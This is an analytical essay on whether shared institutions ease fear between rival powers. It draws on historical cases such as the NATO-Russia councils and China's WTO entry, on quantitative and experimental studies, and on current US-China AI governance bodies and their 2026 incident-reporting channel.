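Either side could stop taking part and lose almost nothing. Russia walked out of the first council, the Permanent Joint Council, in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia. NATO froze contacts in its successor, the NATO-Russia Council, after the Georgian war. Lu and colleagues write that both bodies failed "precisely at the moment when they were needed the most". After 2014 NATO suspended practical cooperation, and the second council met only two or three times a year between 2016 and 2019. It last met in January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

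Under the first council, the allies agreed on a common position before they met the Russians. The new council, set up in 2002, was supposed to treat Russia and each ally as equals, with each country representing itself. But the allies were again coordinating in advance when Schmitt interviewed 39 diplomats and staff at the council between 2015 and 2018 for *How to challenge an international order* (2019). One Russian diplomat told him that Moscow would rather deal with individual nations than face "29 against 1".

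The underlying dispute was that Russia wanted a full voice in European security, while NATO did not want a non-member to be able to veto its decisions. Pouliot dates the damage to late 1994, when the alliance began to plan for new members in Eastern Europe while taking on missions outside its own territory. He argues that Russia's leaders had been willing to follow Western rules, but that these moves revived an older idea of Russia as a great power that takes orders from nobody. That December the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, went to Brussels to sign a partnership programme but refused after seeing NATO's plans.

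James Goldgeier, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, doubts that the West wasted a real chance. President Bill Clinton brought Russian troops into the peacekeeping force in Bosnia, helped create the first council, and wanted Russia in the G8 although his own Treasury thought Russia wasn't ready. Goldgeier asks what would have happened to Poland and its neighbours if NATO had kept them out to please Moscow, and puts more blame on the decline of Russian democracy. Pouliot replies that governments had several workable options in the early 1990s. Both may be right, because a better arrangement for Europe could have been possible and Russia could still have turned against it under a leader like Vladimir Putin.

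Schmitt thinks Russia's desire for status had become stronger than its desire for security, at least from 2014. If Russian officials had mainly feared a clash, they should have welcomed chances to make one less likely. Instead, when NATO asked about a large Russian exercise in 2017, they offered a briefing only on the day it began. They refused to adopt a formal agenda that listed Ukraine, then discussed Ukraine anyway. Russia's top general called for cooperation with the alliance but avoided its senior military officer, a Czech, and invited the American one to meet him.

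This is suggestive, but outsiders can only infer motives from how diplomats carry out their instructions. Secrecy about an exercise could also reflect ordinary military caution. Whatever the motive, the secrecy made Russia's neighbours more nervous. Taking part in the councils showed Russia that it was not an equal, and gave it too little influence to make staying worthwhile.

### China in the World Trade Organization

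When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it accepted detailed rules and a system of tribunals that could authorise other members to retaliate against violations. These commitments went deeper than those in the NATO-Russia councils, but they covered trade, not weapons. American leaders still expected Chinese membership to improve security. Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, quotes Clinton's promise in 2000 that it would "plainly advance the cause of peace in Asia".

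China had the same formal say in the World Trade Organization as any other member but joined on harsher terms. For twelve years, other members could restrict sudden surges of Chinese goods more easily than surges from elsewhere, and for fifteen they could use special methods to calculate anti-dumping duties against it. China accepted these terms because membership gave it secure access to foreign markets, which would have been expensive to lose, at least in the early years.

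American officials did not become less afraid of China. Steinberg (2020), in *What Went Wrong?*, notes that by 2019 Democrats and Republicans agreed on little except that relations with China had become dramatically worse. This happened within about a decade of talk of a strategic partnership. McCourt (2020), in *The End of Engagement*, traces the same change in Washington's view of China, alongside the trade war the Trump administration began in 2018.

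Many Americans concluded that engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade and international bodies, had failed. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) identifies two failed assumptions: that engagement would make China more liberal, and that shared long-term interests would lead to cooperation. Years earlier, the journalist James Mann had asked what would happen if China became rich and fully integrated into the world economy but remained a one-party state. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) treats his concern as vindicated. On this view, as The Japan Times (2019) puts it in a response to Johnston, engagement made China "richer but not freer" and so strengthened an aggressive autocracy.

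In the first part of a three-part reply, Johnston denies that there is a single American-led order for China to accept or reject. China strongly supports the United Nations and state sovereignty, opposes international rules on political rights, and falls in between on trade. Its official tariffs were much lower in 2019 than in the 1990s, and the largest drop followed its entry into the WTO. The record on other barriers is more mixed. For example, an OECD index for 2014 to 2018 showed barriers to trade in services falling in eight sectors and rising in ten, mostly by small amounts. Johnston accepts that weak protection of intellectual property and theft of technology have persisted.

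In 1997 Clinton listed six areas, from arms control to the environment, in which engagement should draw China into international arrangements. Johnston thinks it more or less did in all of them except human rights, where he sees no progress and, under Xi Jinping, severe regression. He also calls China an obvious outlier on the law of the sea, which Clinton had not listed.

Johnston also argues that American officials never promised democracy. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, said that political progress in China was "by no means inevitable", and George W. Bush said as a candidate that there were no guarantees. In Johnston's account, officials expected trade to liberalise Chinese society, and to some extent it did. They thought that changing the government would require outside pressure, which Washington seldom applied. MacroPolo (2019) similarly concluded that Clinton-era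 public sources do not support the charge of an "abject failure".

The record does not fit Johnston's account neatly. In early 1997 Clinton compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a prediction that pressure for change would grow inside China. That reading is possible, but a listener could reasonably have heard a stronger prediction.

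Finally, Johnston asks what would have happened without engagement. Critics assume that the United States would have started to contain China two decades earlier and would now be safer. He thinks it might instead have faced a poorer but fully mobilised China, shut out of world markets, pressing harder on Taiwan and helping North Korea and Iran to build nuclear weapons. Neither account can be tested, but critics still need to say what would have happened without engagement, because showing that relations got worse is not enough to make their case.

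Some of this dispute is about timing. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a review of a book by the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg, says the policy simply "hasn't succeeded yet". A weakness of this claim is that it is difficult to refute at any date. Friedberg thinks Washington underestimated how resilient and ruthless the Chinese Communist Party was.

The two camps argue about whether China became freer and whether it keeps to the rules, but say little about fear. A country that follows trade rules can still frighten its neighbours if it grows strong enough. China's economy was roughly ten times larger in dollar terms in 2019 than in 2001, partly because of open markets. The WTO therefore added to the shift in power that a binding institution is supposed to make safe, and its rules did not govern how China used its navy.

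The rules also failed to bind the established power, the United States. It imposed its tariffs in 2018 without first winning a case, and it blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. Both countries stayed in the WTO, and each could ignore the parts it found most inconvenient.

### Do security institutions work best with one great power?

Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, gives a general reason to expect trouble when rival powers share an institution. Great powers write an institution's rules to match the balance of power at the time. When the balance shifts, a great power that has gained strength demands better rules and breaks the old ones if it does not get them. Smaller states are too weak to do this and have to accept the rules they are given. Choi therefore expects institutions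 to last best through a large shift in power when they contain only one great power and their rules mainly restrain the small members.

Choi tests this on three institutions. The Concert of Europe, which included every great power and was meant to restrain them all, broke down in the Crimean War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes several great powers but mostly restrains states without nuclear weapons, and it has survived with some damage. NATO, with the United States as its only great power, has done best.

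The NATO-Russia councils fit the argument well. They put a second great power opposite the United States, and Russia became harder to deal with as it recovered from its weakness in the 1990s. The Baruch Plan also fits because it would have bound two great powers by the same rules, although Choi's theory concerns how institutions survive and the one proposed in the plan was never created.

ASEAN and ABACC fit Choi's argument less well. Choi expects security institutions made up only of minor powers to have little or no effect, because they cannot restrain a great power, but neither body was meant to do that. Choi's minimum test of effectiveness is that members do not fight each other. Indonesia and Malaysia have passed it since 1967, and Argentina and Brazil since 1991. Choi could fairly answer that these pairs would have stayed at peace anyway, or that great powers kept order in the background.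 ASEAN's wider record gives that answer some support, since Thailand and Cambodia, both members, fought across their border with rockets and air strikes in 2025.

Choi's definition of security excludes the WTO. If the argument is applied to the WTO anyway, it partly fits, since the United States and China clashed over the rules as China rose. But Choi expects the declining power to defend the old rules, and the United States, the declining power in this case, disabled the WTO's appeals body.

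A larger difficulty in using this work to judge whether inclusion reduces fear is that Choi measures cooperation and the absence of war, not fear. An institution that leaves its strongest member free to do as it likes may last a long time without making anyone less afraid of that member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is durable partly because it requires so little of the United States and Russia, and for the same reason it has done little to calm either about the other's arsenal. An AI agreement that mainly stopped third countries from building dangerous systems might be equally durable, but it would leave the United States and China as worried about each other as before.

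### What five cases cannot prove

| Institution | What it demanded | Was the rival a peer? | Cost of leaving | What happened to fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never set up) | Pooled control | No | Threat of punishment | Rose, mostly for other reasons |
| ASEAN, 1967 | Talks | Yes, and the largest member | Almost none | Fell slowly, after a new government had made peace |
| ABACC, 1991 | Inspection | Yes | Suspicion of a bomb programme | Fell beforehand and stayed low |
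| NATO-Russia councils, 1997 and 2002 | Talks | On paper from 2002, disputed in practice | Almost none | Low in 2006, high after 2014 |
| WTO, 2001 | Rules and tribunals on trade | Equal say, harsher terms | Loss of secure market access | Rose as China grew |

Fear ended up lower in the two cases where the rival was clearly a peer (third column), but five cases are too few to show that equal standing made the difference. Even if each of the first three questions had only two possible answers, there would be eight combinations, and at least three of them would be missing here. The cases are also famous, and the people who picked them already knew how they had ended, so a different five could suggest a different conclusion.

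It is more useful to compare two cases in the table, ASEAN and the NATO-Russia councils. Both required little of their members and were easy to leave, yet fear fell in the first case and rose in the second. The obvious difference lies outside the institutions. Suharto had abandoned his predecessor's campaign against Malaysia before Indonesia joined ASEAN, whereas Russian policy hardened after Russia joined the councils.

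That makes it plausible that rivals mostly form such institutions after their relations have begun to improve. Indonesia and Malaysia made peace a year before ASEAN was founded, and Argentina and Brazil had been improving relations for twelve years before they created ABACC. Such an institution can still matter if it keeps relations from worsening again, but evidence of that would require a case in which relations worsened and the institution kept working. The NATO-Russia councils failed when relations worsened, and ABACC has not yet been through such a period.

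Argentina's relations with Chile give some idea of what might have happened between Argentina and Brazil without ABACC. Argentina and Chile came within hours of war over islands in the Beagle Channel in December 1978, accepted papal mediation, and signed a peace treaty in 1984. They grew much friendlier over the following decade without any joint inspection agency. Perhaps the end of military rule in Argentina would have calmed Brazil in the same way. But Chile had no enrichment plants for Argentina to worry about, so the comparison doesn't show whether Brazil and Argentina needed the inspectors.

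## Do states that share institutions fight or fear each other less?

Political scientists have also compared thousands of pairs of countries, because a few famous cases cannot show what usually happens when rivals share an institution. They wanted to know whether pairs that belong to more of the same organisations have fewer armed disputes. The best-known early study found that they do. Some later studies, using other samples and methods, found no effect or more disputes. Almost all of this work is about disputes, and the best evidence about fear comes from a few experiments.

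### Counting shared memberships

Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, tested whether the number of organisations two countries both belonged to in one year predicted an armed dispute between them in the next. They studied neighbouring countries and pairs that included at least one of five major powers from 1950 to 1985. This gave them 19,752 observations, each covering one pair in one year. On average, a pair shared 33 organisations. They allowed for democracy, trade, alliances, relative power, economic growth and a common border.

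A typical pair of neighbours had a 9.3% chance of a dispute in any year. If they shared one standard deviation more memberships, which the published results imply was about 17 organisations, the chance was 7.2%. That is a drop of 23%, or roughly one fewer year of dispute in every 48. If both were fully democratic but shared no additional memberships, the chance was 6.1%.

Russett and colleagues gave every organisation the same weight, so a minor technical body counted as much as NATO. They knew this was crude but thought any other weighting would be arbitrary. They also left out organisations with only two members, so a count like theirs would miss both the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing and ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency of Argentina and Brazil. Their result concerns how many organisations two countries share overall, and it provides little evidence about whether a particular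 body would calm a particular pair.

### When friends join first

Friendly countries join organisations together more readily than hostile ones, so members would have fewer disputes than non-members even if the organisations did nothing. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of countries, each with a 2% chance of a dispute in any year, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 12% chance. If membership changes nobody's behaviour but friendly pairs are more likely to be members, the expected dispute rate will still be lower among members.

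| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Expected disputes in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share an organisation | 80 | 20 | 4 | 4% |
| Do not share one | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10% |

In this example, sharing an organisation appears to cut disputes by 60%, although it has no effect. A researcher who knew which pairs were friendly would find no difference between friendly members and friendly non-members. But friendliness is hard to observe, so researchers use substitutes such as alliances. If half of the friendly pairs were allied and none of the hostile ones were, then among pairs without an alliance, members would still have a dispute rate of 5.3%, against 10.9% for non-members. Controlling for alliances would therefore remove only a small part of the error.

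A study that counts only memberships and disputes could easily credit shared organisations with an improvement in relations that began without them. The United States and China are an example. Russett and colleagues note that the two countries shared no organisations before 1971. Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations that October, other memberships followed, and relations became much less hostile. But Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had already flown secretly to Beijing in July, when both governments were worried about the Soviet Union.

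A change of government can produce the same pattern. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006) argue in *Democratization and International Organizations* that countries moving towards democracy are especially likely to join international organisations, because their leaders have trouble making credible commitments on their own. A new democracy may also get on better with democratic neighbours. The change of government would then explain both its additional memberships and its fewer disputes.

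To try to deal with this problem, Russett and colleagues measured memberships a year before disputes, although a one-year gap does little to rule out the influence of a friendship that has lasted for decades. They also ran the analysis in reverse and found that pairs with a dispute in one year shared about two fewer organisations the next year than otherwise similar pairs. They suggest that peace and membership reinforce each other. If so, the 23% figure may well be too high, because it would partly reflect the effect of peace on membership. Organisations that deliberately bring enemies together would bias it downwards.

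The best test would have estimated the effect of shared institutions on conflict and the effect of conflict on shared institutions at the same time. Russett and colleagues tried three techniques for this, but they gave very different results, even on whether some effects were positive or negative. The researchers reported the problem in a footnote and left it for later research.

### A result that changes with the method

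*Power Positions*, by Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, reviews the contradictory findings that followed. In 1999 Oneal and Russett again linked shared memberships to fewer disputes. Two years later Gartzke, Li and Boehmer adjusted for how long each pair of countries had been at peace, and found that pairs with more shared memberships had more conflict. The adjustment matters because countries that have long been at peace tend to stay that way and have had more time to join organisations together. Kinsella and Russett confirmed the reversal in 2002. Yet Russett and colleagues had made a similar adjustment to their data for 1950 to 1985, and it had strengthened the link between shared memberships and peace.

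Hafner-Burton and Montgomery's analysis covers 149,403 observations from 1885 to 1992. In their main model, pairs of states with more shared memberships had slightly more disputes. When they counted only the first year of each dispute, or used a different statistical technique, such pairs had slightly fewer. Because the direction of the result changes with these technical choices, I would not rely on the simple count of shared memberships as evidence either way.

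Membership might go with more disputes because countries that belong to many organisations also tend to have more interests abroad and more occasions to clash over them. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, allowed for this by measuring how many diplomatic missions each country sent and received. They then found no significant relationship between peace and the number of shared organisations when they treated all organisations alike.

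### Do some organisations work better than others?

Boehmer and colleagues argue that an organisation is more likely to prevent disputes if it has a developed structure and a mandate to deal with security, so researchers should not treat all organisations alike. This makes sense, since a fisheries commission has no obvious way to stop a border clash. Their argument also suggests that the talks Washington and Beijing have agreed to would do less to prevent disputes than an institution with inspectors or settled procedures.

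An organisation's design may also matter. In *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010) found that pairs of states that shared more organisations had shorter disputes between 1950 and 2000. Organisations designed to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, but those able to give members better information about each other made no difference to their length.

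This supports binding more than it supports the idea that members will calm down once they know more about each other. But it concerns disputes that have already started, and information might still prevent others from starting. A dispute can also end quickly because one side gives in, and that side may be more afraid afterwards.

Shannon and colleagues also corrected for selection differently from the example above. They adjusted for the fact that countries that get into disputes are unusual. This adjustment alone does not rule out the possibility that pairs with milder quarrels were more willing to join the same organisations.

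By 2006 Russett was less confident about organisations in general, and Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, acknowledge that the link from organisations to peace had proved less robust than the links from democracy and trade. They argue that organisations made up mostly of democracies do promote peace, because such organisations make promises more believable, help to settle disputes and influence how members think. The selection problem is severe here, since two democracies are less likely to have a dispute even without a shared organisation, so the evidence has to show that the organisation reduces disputes further.

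Even if the finding is right, it offers little encouragement for an AI body built around the United States and China. Such a body would have to admit many other democracies to be mostly democratic, and China might then object that it was outnumbered, as Russian diplomats did at NATO.

The statistical studies are least useful for judging deep institutions. Egeberg (2024) reviews this research in *International organizations, the EU and peace among member states* and describes the findings on peace among members as ambiguous. The review suggests that an organisation's structure could explain some of the disagreement, and that the European Union may be better than others at keeping its members from splitting into opposing camps. But the European Union is arguably the only organisation that has clearly gone beyond cooperation between governments. Researchers cannot estimate an average effect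 from one example, so they still depend on the European history to judge pooled control.

### Do members come to want the same things?

Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, studied states' interests rather than how often they fight. They tested whether two countries' interests become more similar over time if they share organisations with a developed structure, and found strong support for this both worldwide and in narrower regional samples.

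Bearce and Bondanella addressed rival explanations partly by looking at when members' positions changed. If organisations mainly gave members new information, those positions should shift soon after members received it. The change was more gradual, which is what socialisation should produce. Taninchev (2015) extends the argument in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*. She expects members' interests to converge more in organisations where officials often meet and work together, because they have more chances to persuade each other.

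Socialisation should produce gradual change, but seeing such change does not prove that socialisation caused it. Two countries that are both becoming richer, or more worried about a third, might also grow more alike and join more organisations over the same decade. Political scientists often infer a country's interests from its votes at the United Nations, but a government may change its votes because membership brings rewards, even if its interests stay the same.

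States whose aims converge would not necessarily fear each other less. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and that shared aim is one reason each worries about the other. Agreement on what a safe AI system looks like would help more, but neither government would learn from it what the other planned to do with such a system.

### Fewer disputes or less fear?

Hafner-Burton and Montgomery's main finding shows why fewer disputes need not mean less fear. They argue that organisations create a ranking of countries. They measure a country's "prestige" by adding up the number of organisations it shares with each other country. In their made-up example of four countries, France shares four organisations with the United States and two with China, so its prestige is 6. North Korea shares one organisation with China and none with the others, so its prestige is 1.

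In the study's data, pairs of countries with a large gap in prestige had fewer disputes, though one might expect unequal positions to cause resentment and conflict. With all other variables at their averages, the chance of a dispute was 0.29% a year for two countries of equal prestige and 0.06% for a pair with the largest gap. The largest gap is an extreme case, but larger gaps went with fewer disputes in every test that included prestige.

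This seems to contradict the argument that a rival calms down once it has equal standing. Two countries of similar prestige may each expect other governments to support them in a confrontation, whereas a large gap makes it clearer who would prevail, so the weaker side settles early. But if that is the reason, unequal pairs may have fewer disputes because the weaker country is afraid. The measure also counts ties rather than respect. Russia gained ties by joining organisations with Western countries in the 1990s, whether or not those countries treated it as an equal.

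Conflict may also depend on which other states belong to the same institutions. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery sorted countries into clusters with similar patterns of membership, and found more disputes when at least one country in a pair belonged to a large cluster. They based part of their reasoning on research that found larger groups of schoolboys tended to be more aggressive, which may not apply to governments. This finding was also less stable than the one about prestige. *The networked peace* (2017) also uses clusters of states that share many organisations instead of simple counts. Neither approach measures whether the countries in a cluster feel safe.

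### Experiments on fear

Experiments can measure perceived threat directly. Researchers randomly assign what each person reads, which largely removes the selection problem because people who already trust the rival cannot choose the more reassuring text.

In 2007, David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero published an early set of such experiments, run in the United States and Spain. Participants felt less threatened by another country if they thought it shared an identity with their own. This fits the hope that institutions can create a sense of belonging. But a shared identity is much more than shared membership, and the experiments did not test whether joining an organisation produces one. Regular meetings on AI safety seem unlikely to give Americans and Chinese a common identity any time soon.

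Supporters of dialogue often hope, more modestly, that each side will learn to see the situation as the other does. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Both publics showed signs of security-dilemma thinking, especially the Chinese public. Asking people to take the other side's perspective often moved their policy preferences towards escalation instead of cooperation.

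Someone who already believes that Beijing is hostile will probably imagine a hostile government when asked to think like Beijing. Even a fair-minded person may realise that the other side is frightened, conclude that frightened governments sometimes attack, and decide to prepare. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns that using perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperceptions carries risks. An AI dialogue that only taught each government how the other saw the race could therefore make both more anxious. To reduce their fear, it would also need to give them some reason to think the danger was smaller.

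Confidence may not reduce fear either. *The Damocles Delusion*, which combines experiments with an analysis of government records, finds that people who feel powerful see more threats. It reports that participants in an American experiment perceived more threat when their side's power was rising than when it was declining. In American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, a stronger sense of American power was correlated with greater alarm about the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong, though this does not show that one caused the other.

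This is in tension with the commitment problem, in which the declining state has the most reason to worry. Both could be true, since a declining state may have good reason to attack early while a rising one sees dangers everywhere. But the rising state's fear suggests that an American lead in AI would not necessarily make Washington more relaxed about China.

### Would officials react in the same way?

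Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. This weakens the objection that survey experiments on the public reveal little about foreign policy because ordinary people don't make it. In an earlier experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that costly signals changed politicians' estimates of a country's resolve, as they did the public's. The size of the change depended more on a politician's general outlook on foreign policy than on political or military experience.

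Governments usually judge a rival in committees, though, and committees may change their views less readily than individuals. Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less after receiving new information. Resolve differs from hostility, because a peaceful country can be determined to defend itself. But if groups are equally slow to revise their views of a rival's intentions, a rival's acceptance of inspection would reassure a government less than Bayes' rule implies.

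Experiments may also overstate how much a single piece of information would matter in real life. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated and extended several survey experiments with different amounts of detail. Added context weakened the effects, and in some situations the results depended on which countries the text named. An official reading about a new AI agreement with China would also remember years of disputes over chips, Taiwan and espionage.

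The experiments described here show that perceived threat can change and that understanding a rival does not reliably reduce it. They did not test the effect of membership, because none told participants that a rival had joined an AI agreement or that others had kept it out.

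## Which AI institutions include both the United States and China, and what have they changed?

The United States and China belong to several of the same AI bodies, but as of early December 2026 these offer only talks, the shallowest form of inclusion. None has rules precise enough for one government to detect when the other breaks them, and none can inspect a laboratory or control a data centre. Governments cooperate more closely in two smaller groups, where they test AI models together or coordinate chip supplies, but China belongs to neither.

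| Body or meeting | United States | China | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Talks |
| AI summit, Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Talks |
| AI summit, Paris, 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Talks |
| AI summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Talks |
| Military AI summit, The Hague, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Talks |
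| Military AI summit, Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Talks |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, 2026 | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign | Talks |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN member, voted against appointing the panel | UN member | Talks |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Not a member | Talks and joint testing |
| Pax Silica | Leader | Not a member | Coordination of supply chains |
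| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Leader | Talks, judging by its stated aims |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Member | Member | Talks and a promise to report serious incidents |

### Who signed what

Britain controversially invited China to the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries signed the summit's declaration, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

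The United States and China did not endorse the same AI summit text again until 2026. At Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, did join American firms in making voluntary safety promises. At Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes in a speech at the Paris summit, which a Chinese vice-premier was also attending.

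More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 that dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

These signatures are weak evidence of how much states fear each other. A government may refuse to sign a text because it dislikes the wording or opposes regulation in general, and Britain's refusal in Paris shows that a country can stay out for reasons other than rivalry with China. A government may also sign because the text imposes no obligations.

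The United States and China have moved away from endorsing shared texts at the summits on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Both were among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. About as many countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. If he is right, the fear that these meetings are supposed to ease also discourages governments from signing.

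The United Nations includes both countries, whether or not they support its work on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, with a first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but American and Chinese experts still serve on it as individuals. The panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do.

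### Groups without the rival

The network of AI safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. It brought together government bodies from the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other members, but not China. These bodies have tested models jointly to compare their methods, which is the sort of technical contact many supporters of inclusion would like American and Chinese officials to have.

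Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, coordinates supplies of the chips, minerals and other goods that AI depends on. Its partners include Japan, South Korea, Britain and, since February 2026, India. It is partly meant to make these countries less dependent on China.

China's main project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the countries that signed on 16 July 2026. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that no major Western democracy joined.

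In practice, Pax Silica and WAICO are both exclusive institutions, and there are some signs of the suspicion that Wallander and Keohane expected between opposing camps. Xiao, a Tsinghua scholar, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. But China first proposed WAICO in July 2025 (Gokce 2026), five months before Pax Silica existed. WAICO therefore cannot have started as a reply, though the American group may have given Beijing another reason to finish setting it up.

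Members can also bring one camp's grievances into a body that includes both. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned against using safety measures to deny countries technology. Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip export controls.

### A Chinese institute built to face outwards

The best evidence that an inclusive AI meeting changed anything is the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). A group of Chinese experts launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes at Bletchley, with Chinese officials and scientists attending.

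CnAISDA has only a limited resemblance to the British and American institutes, which test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents and media reports, found few signs that CnAISDA would test models itself, although some of its member organisations do. Its main function was to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes and governments.

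CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, state-backed research centres and ministry research groups, with its listed address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. The coalition gave China a single representative abroad without forcing the government to choose among competing organisations at home or impose tests on companies it was counting on for economic growth. Its leaders said they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the coalition's exact relationship with the government.

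After Bletchley, China may have gone through a process like the one Johnston found at the Conference on Disarmament. Foreign governments had created a type of organisation that China lacked, and Chinese experts already worried about catastrophic risks could argue that the country needed one to be heard. Singer and colleagues think officials backed one mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions. That motive is closer to what Johnston calls social influence than to persuasion.

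Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and in 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The Bletchley summit did not create this concern, but it plausibly gave the people who held it a platform. There is no evidence that CnAISDA has made American officials less afraid. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues expected it to have difficulty working with the United States, because the Trump administration was emphasizing AI's opportunities over its risks and the future of the American institute was uncertain.

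### From Geneva to the incident channel

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to Xiao, the governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue, while the technology changed enormously.

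Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Concern had grown in both capitals the month before, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who valued the talks as a way to see where China was going. Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that remark would have good reason to say less at the next meeting.

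AI then became part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the American trade representative met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their economic discussions and includes a single sentence about AI. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

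The leaders accepted the idea in Washington that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a White House fact sheet announced a regular dialogue, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. According to the fact sheet, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the arrangement the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times.

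Neither announcement explained what would count as an incident. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into a Chinese hospital's network. The company would have to tell officials in Washington, who would then decide whether it was serious enough to report to Beijing. Someone there would have to receive the message, understand it and reach a person with authority. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. Xiao sees a further obstacle in both countries, which is that government has the authority to handle a crisis but much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

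Even a channel that worked perfectly could leave the victim suspicious, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim had noticed anything, because a deliberate attacker would be revealing its own attack. Technical records of what the agent did would also help, but they might expose how the model works or which systems it could enter. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

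The connection with trade may matter as much as the technical details. It puts AI on the agenda of officials who meet often and have authority from their leaders. It may also make the dialogue more likely to end, because the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it. The NATO-Russia councils stopped working during the disputes they existed to manage, and nothing in the announced AI arrangements would prevent the AI dialogue from stopping in the same way.

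### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

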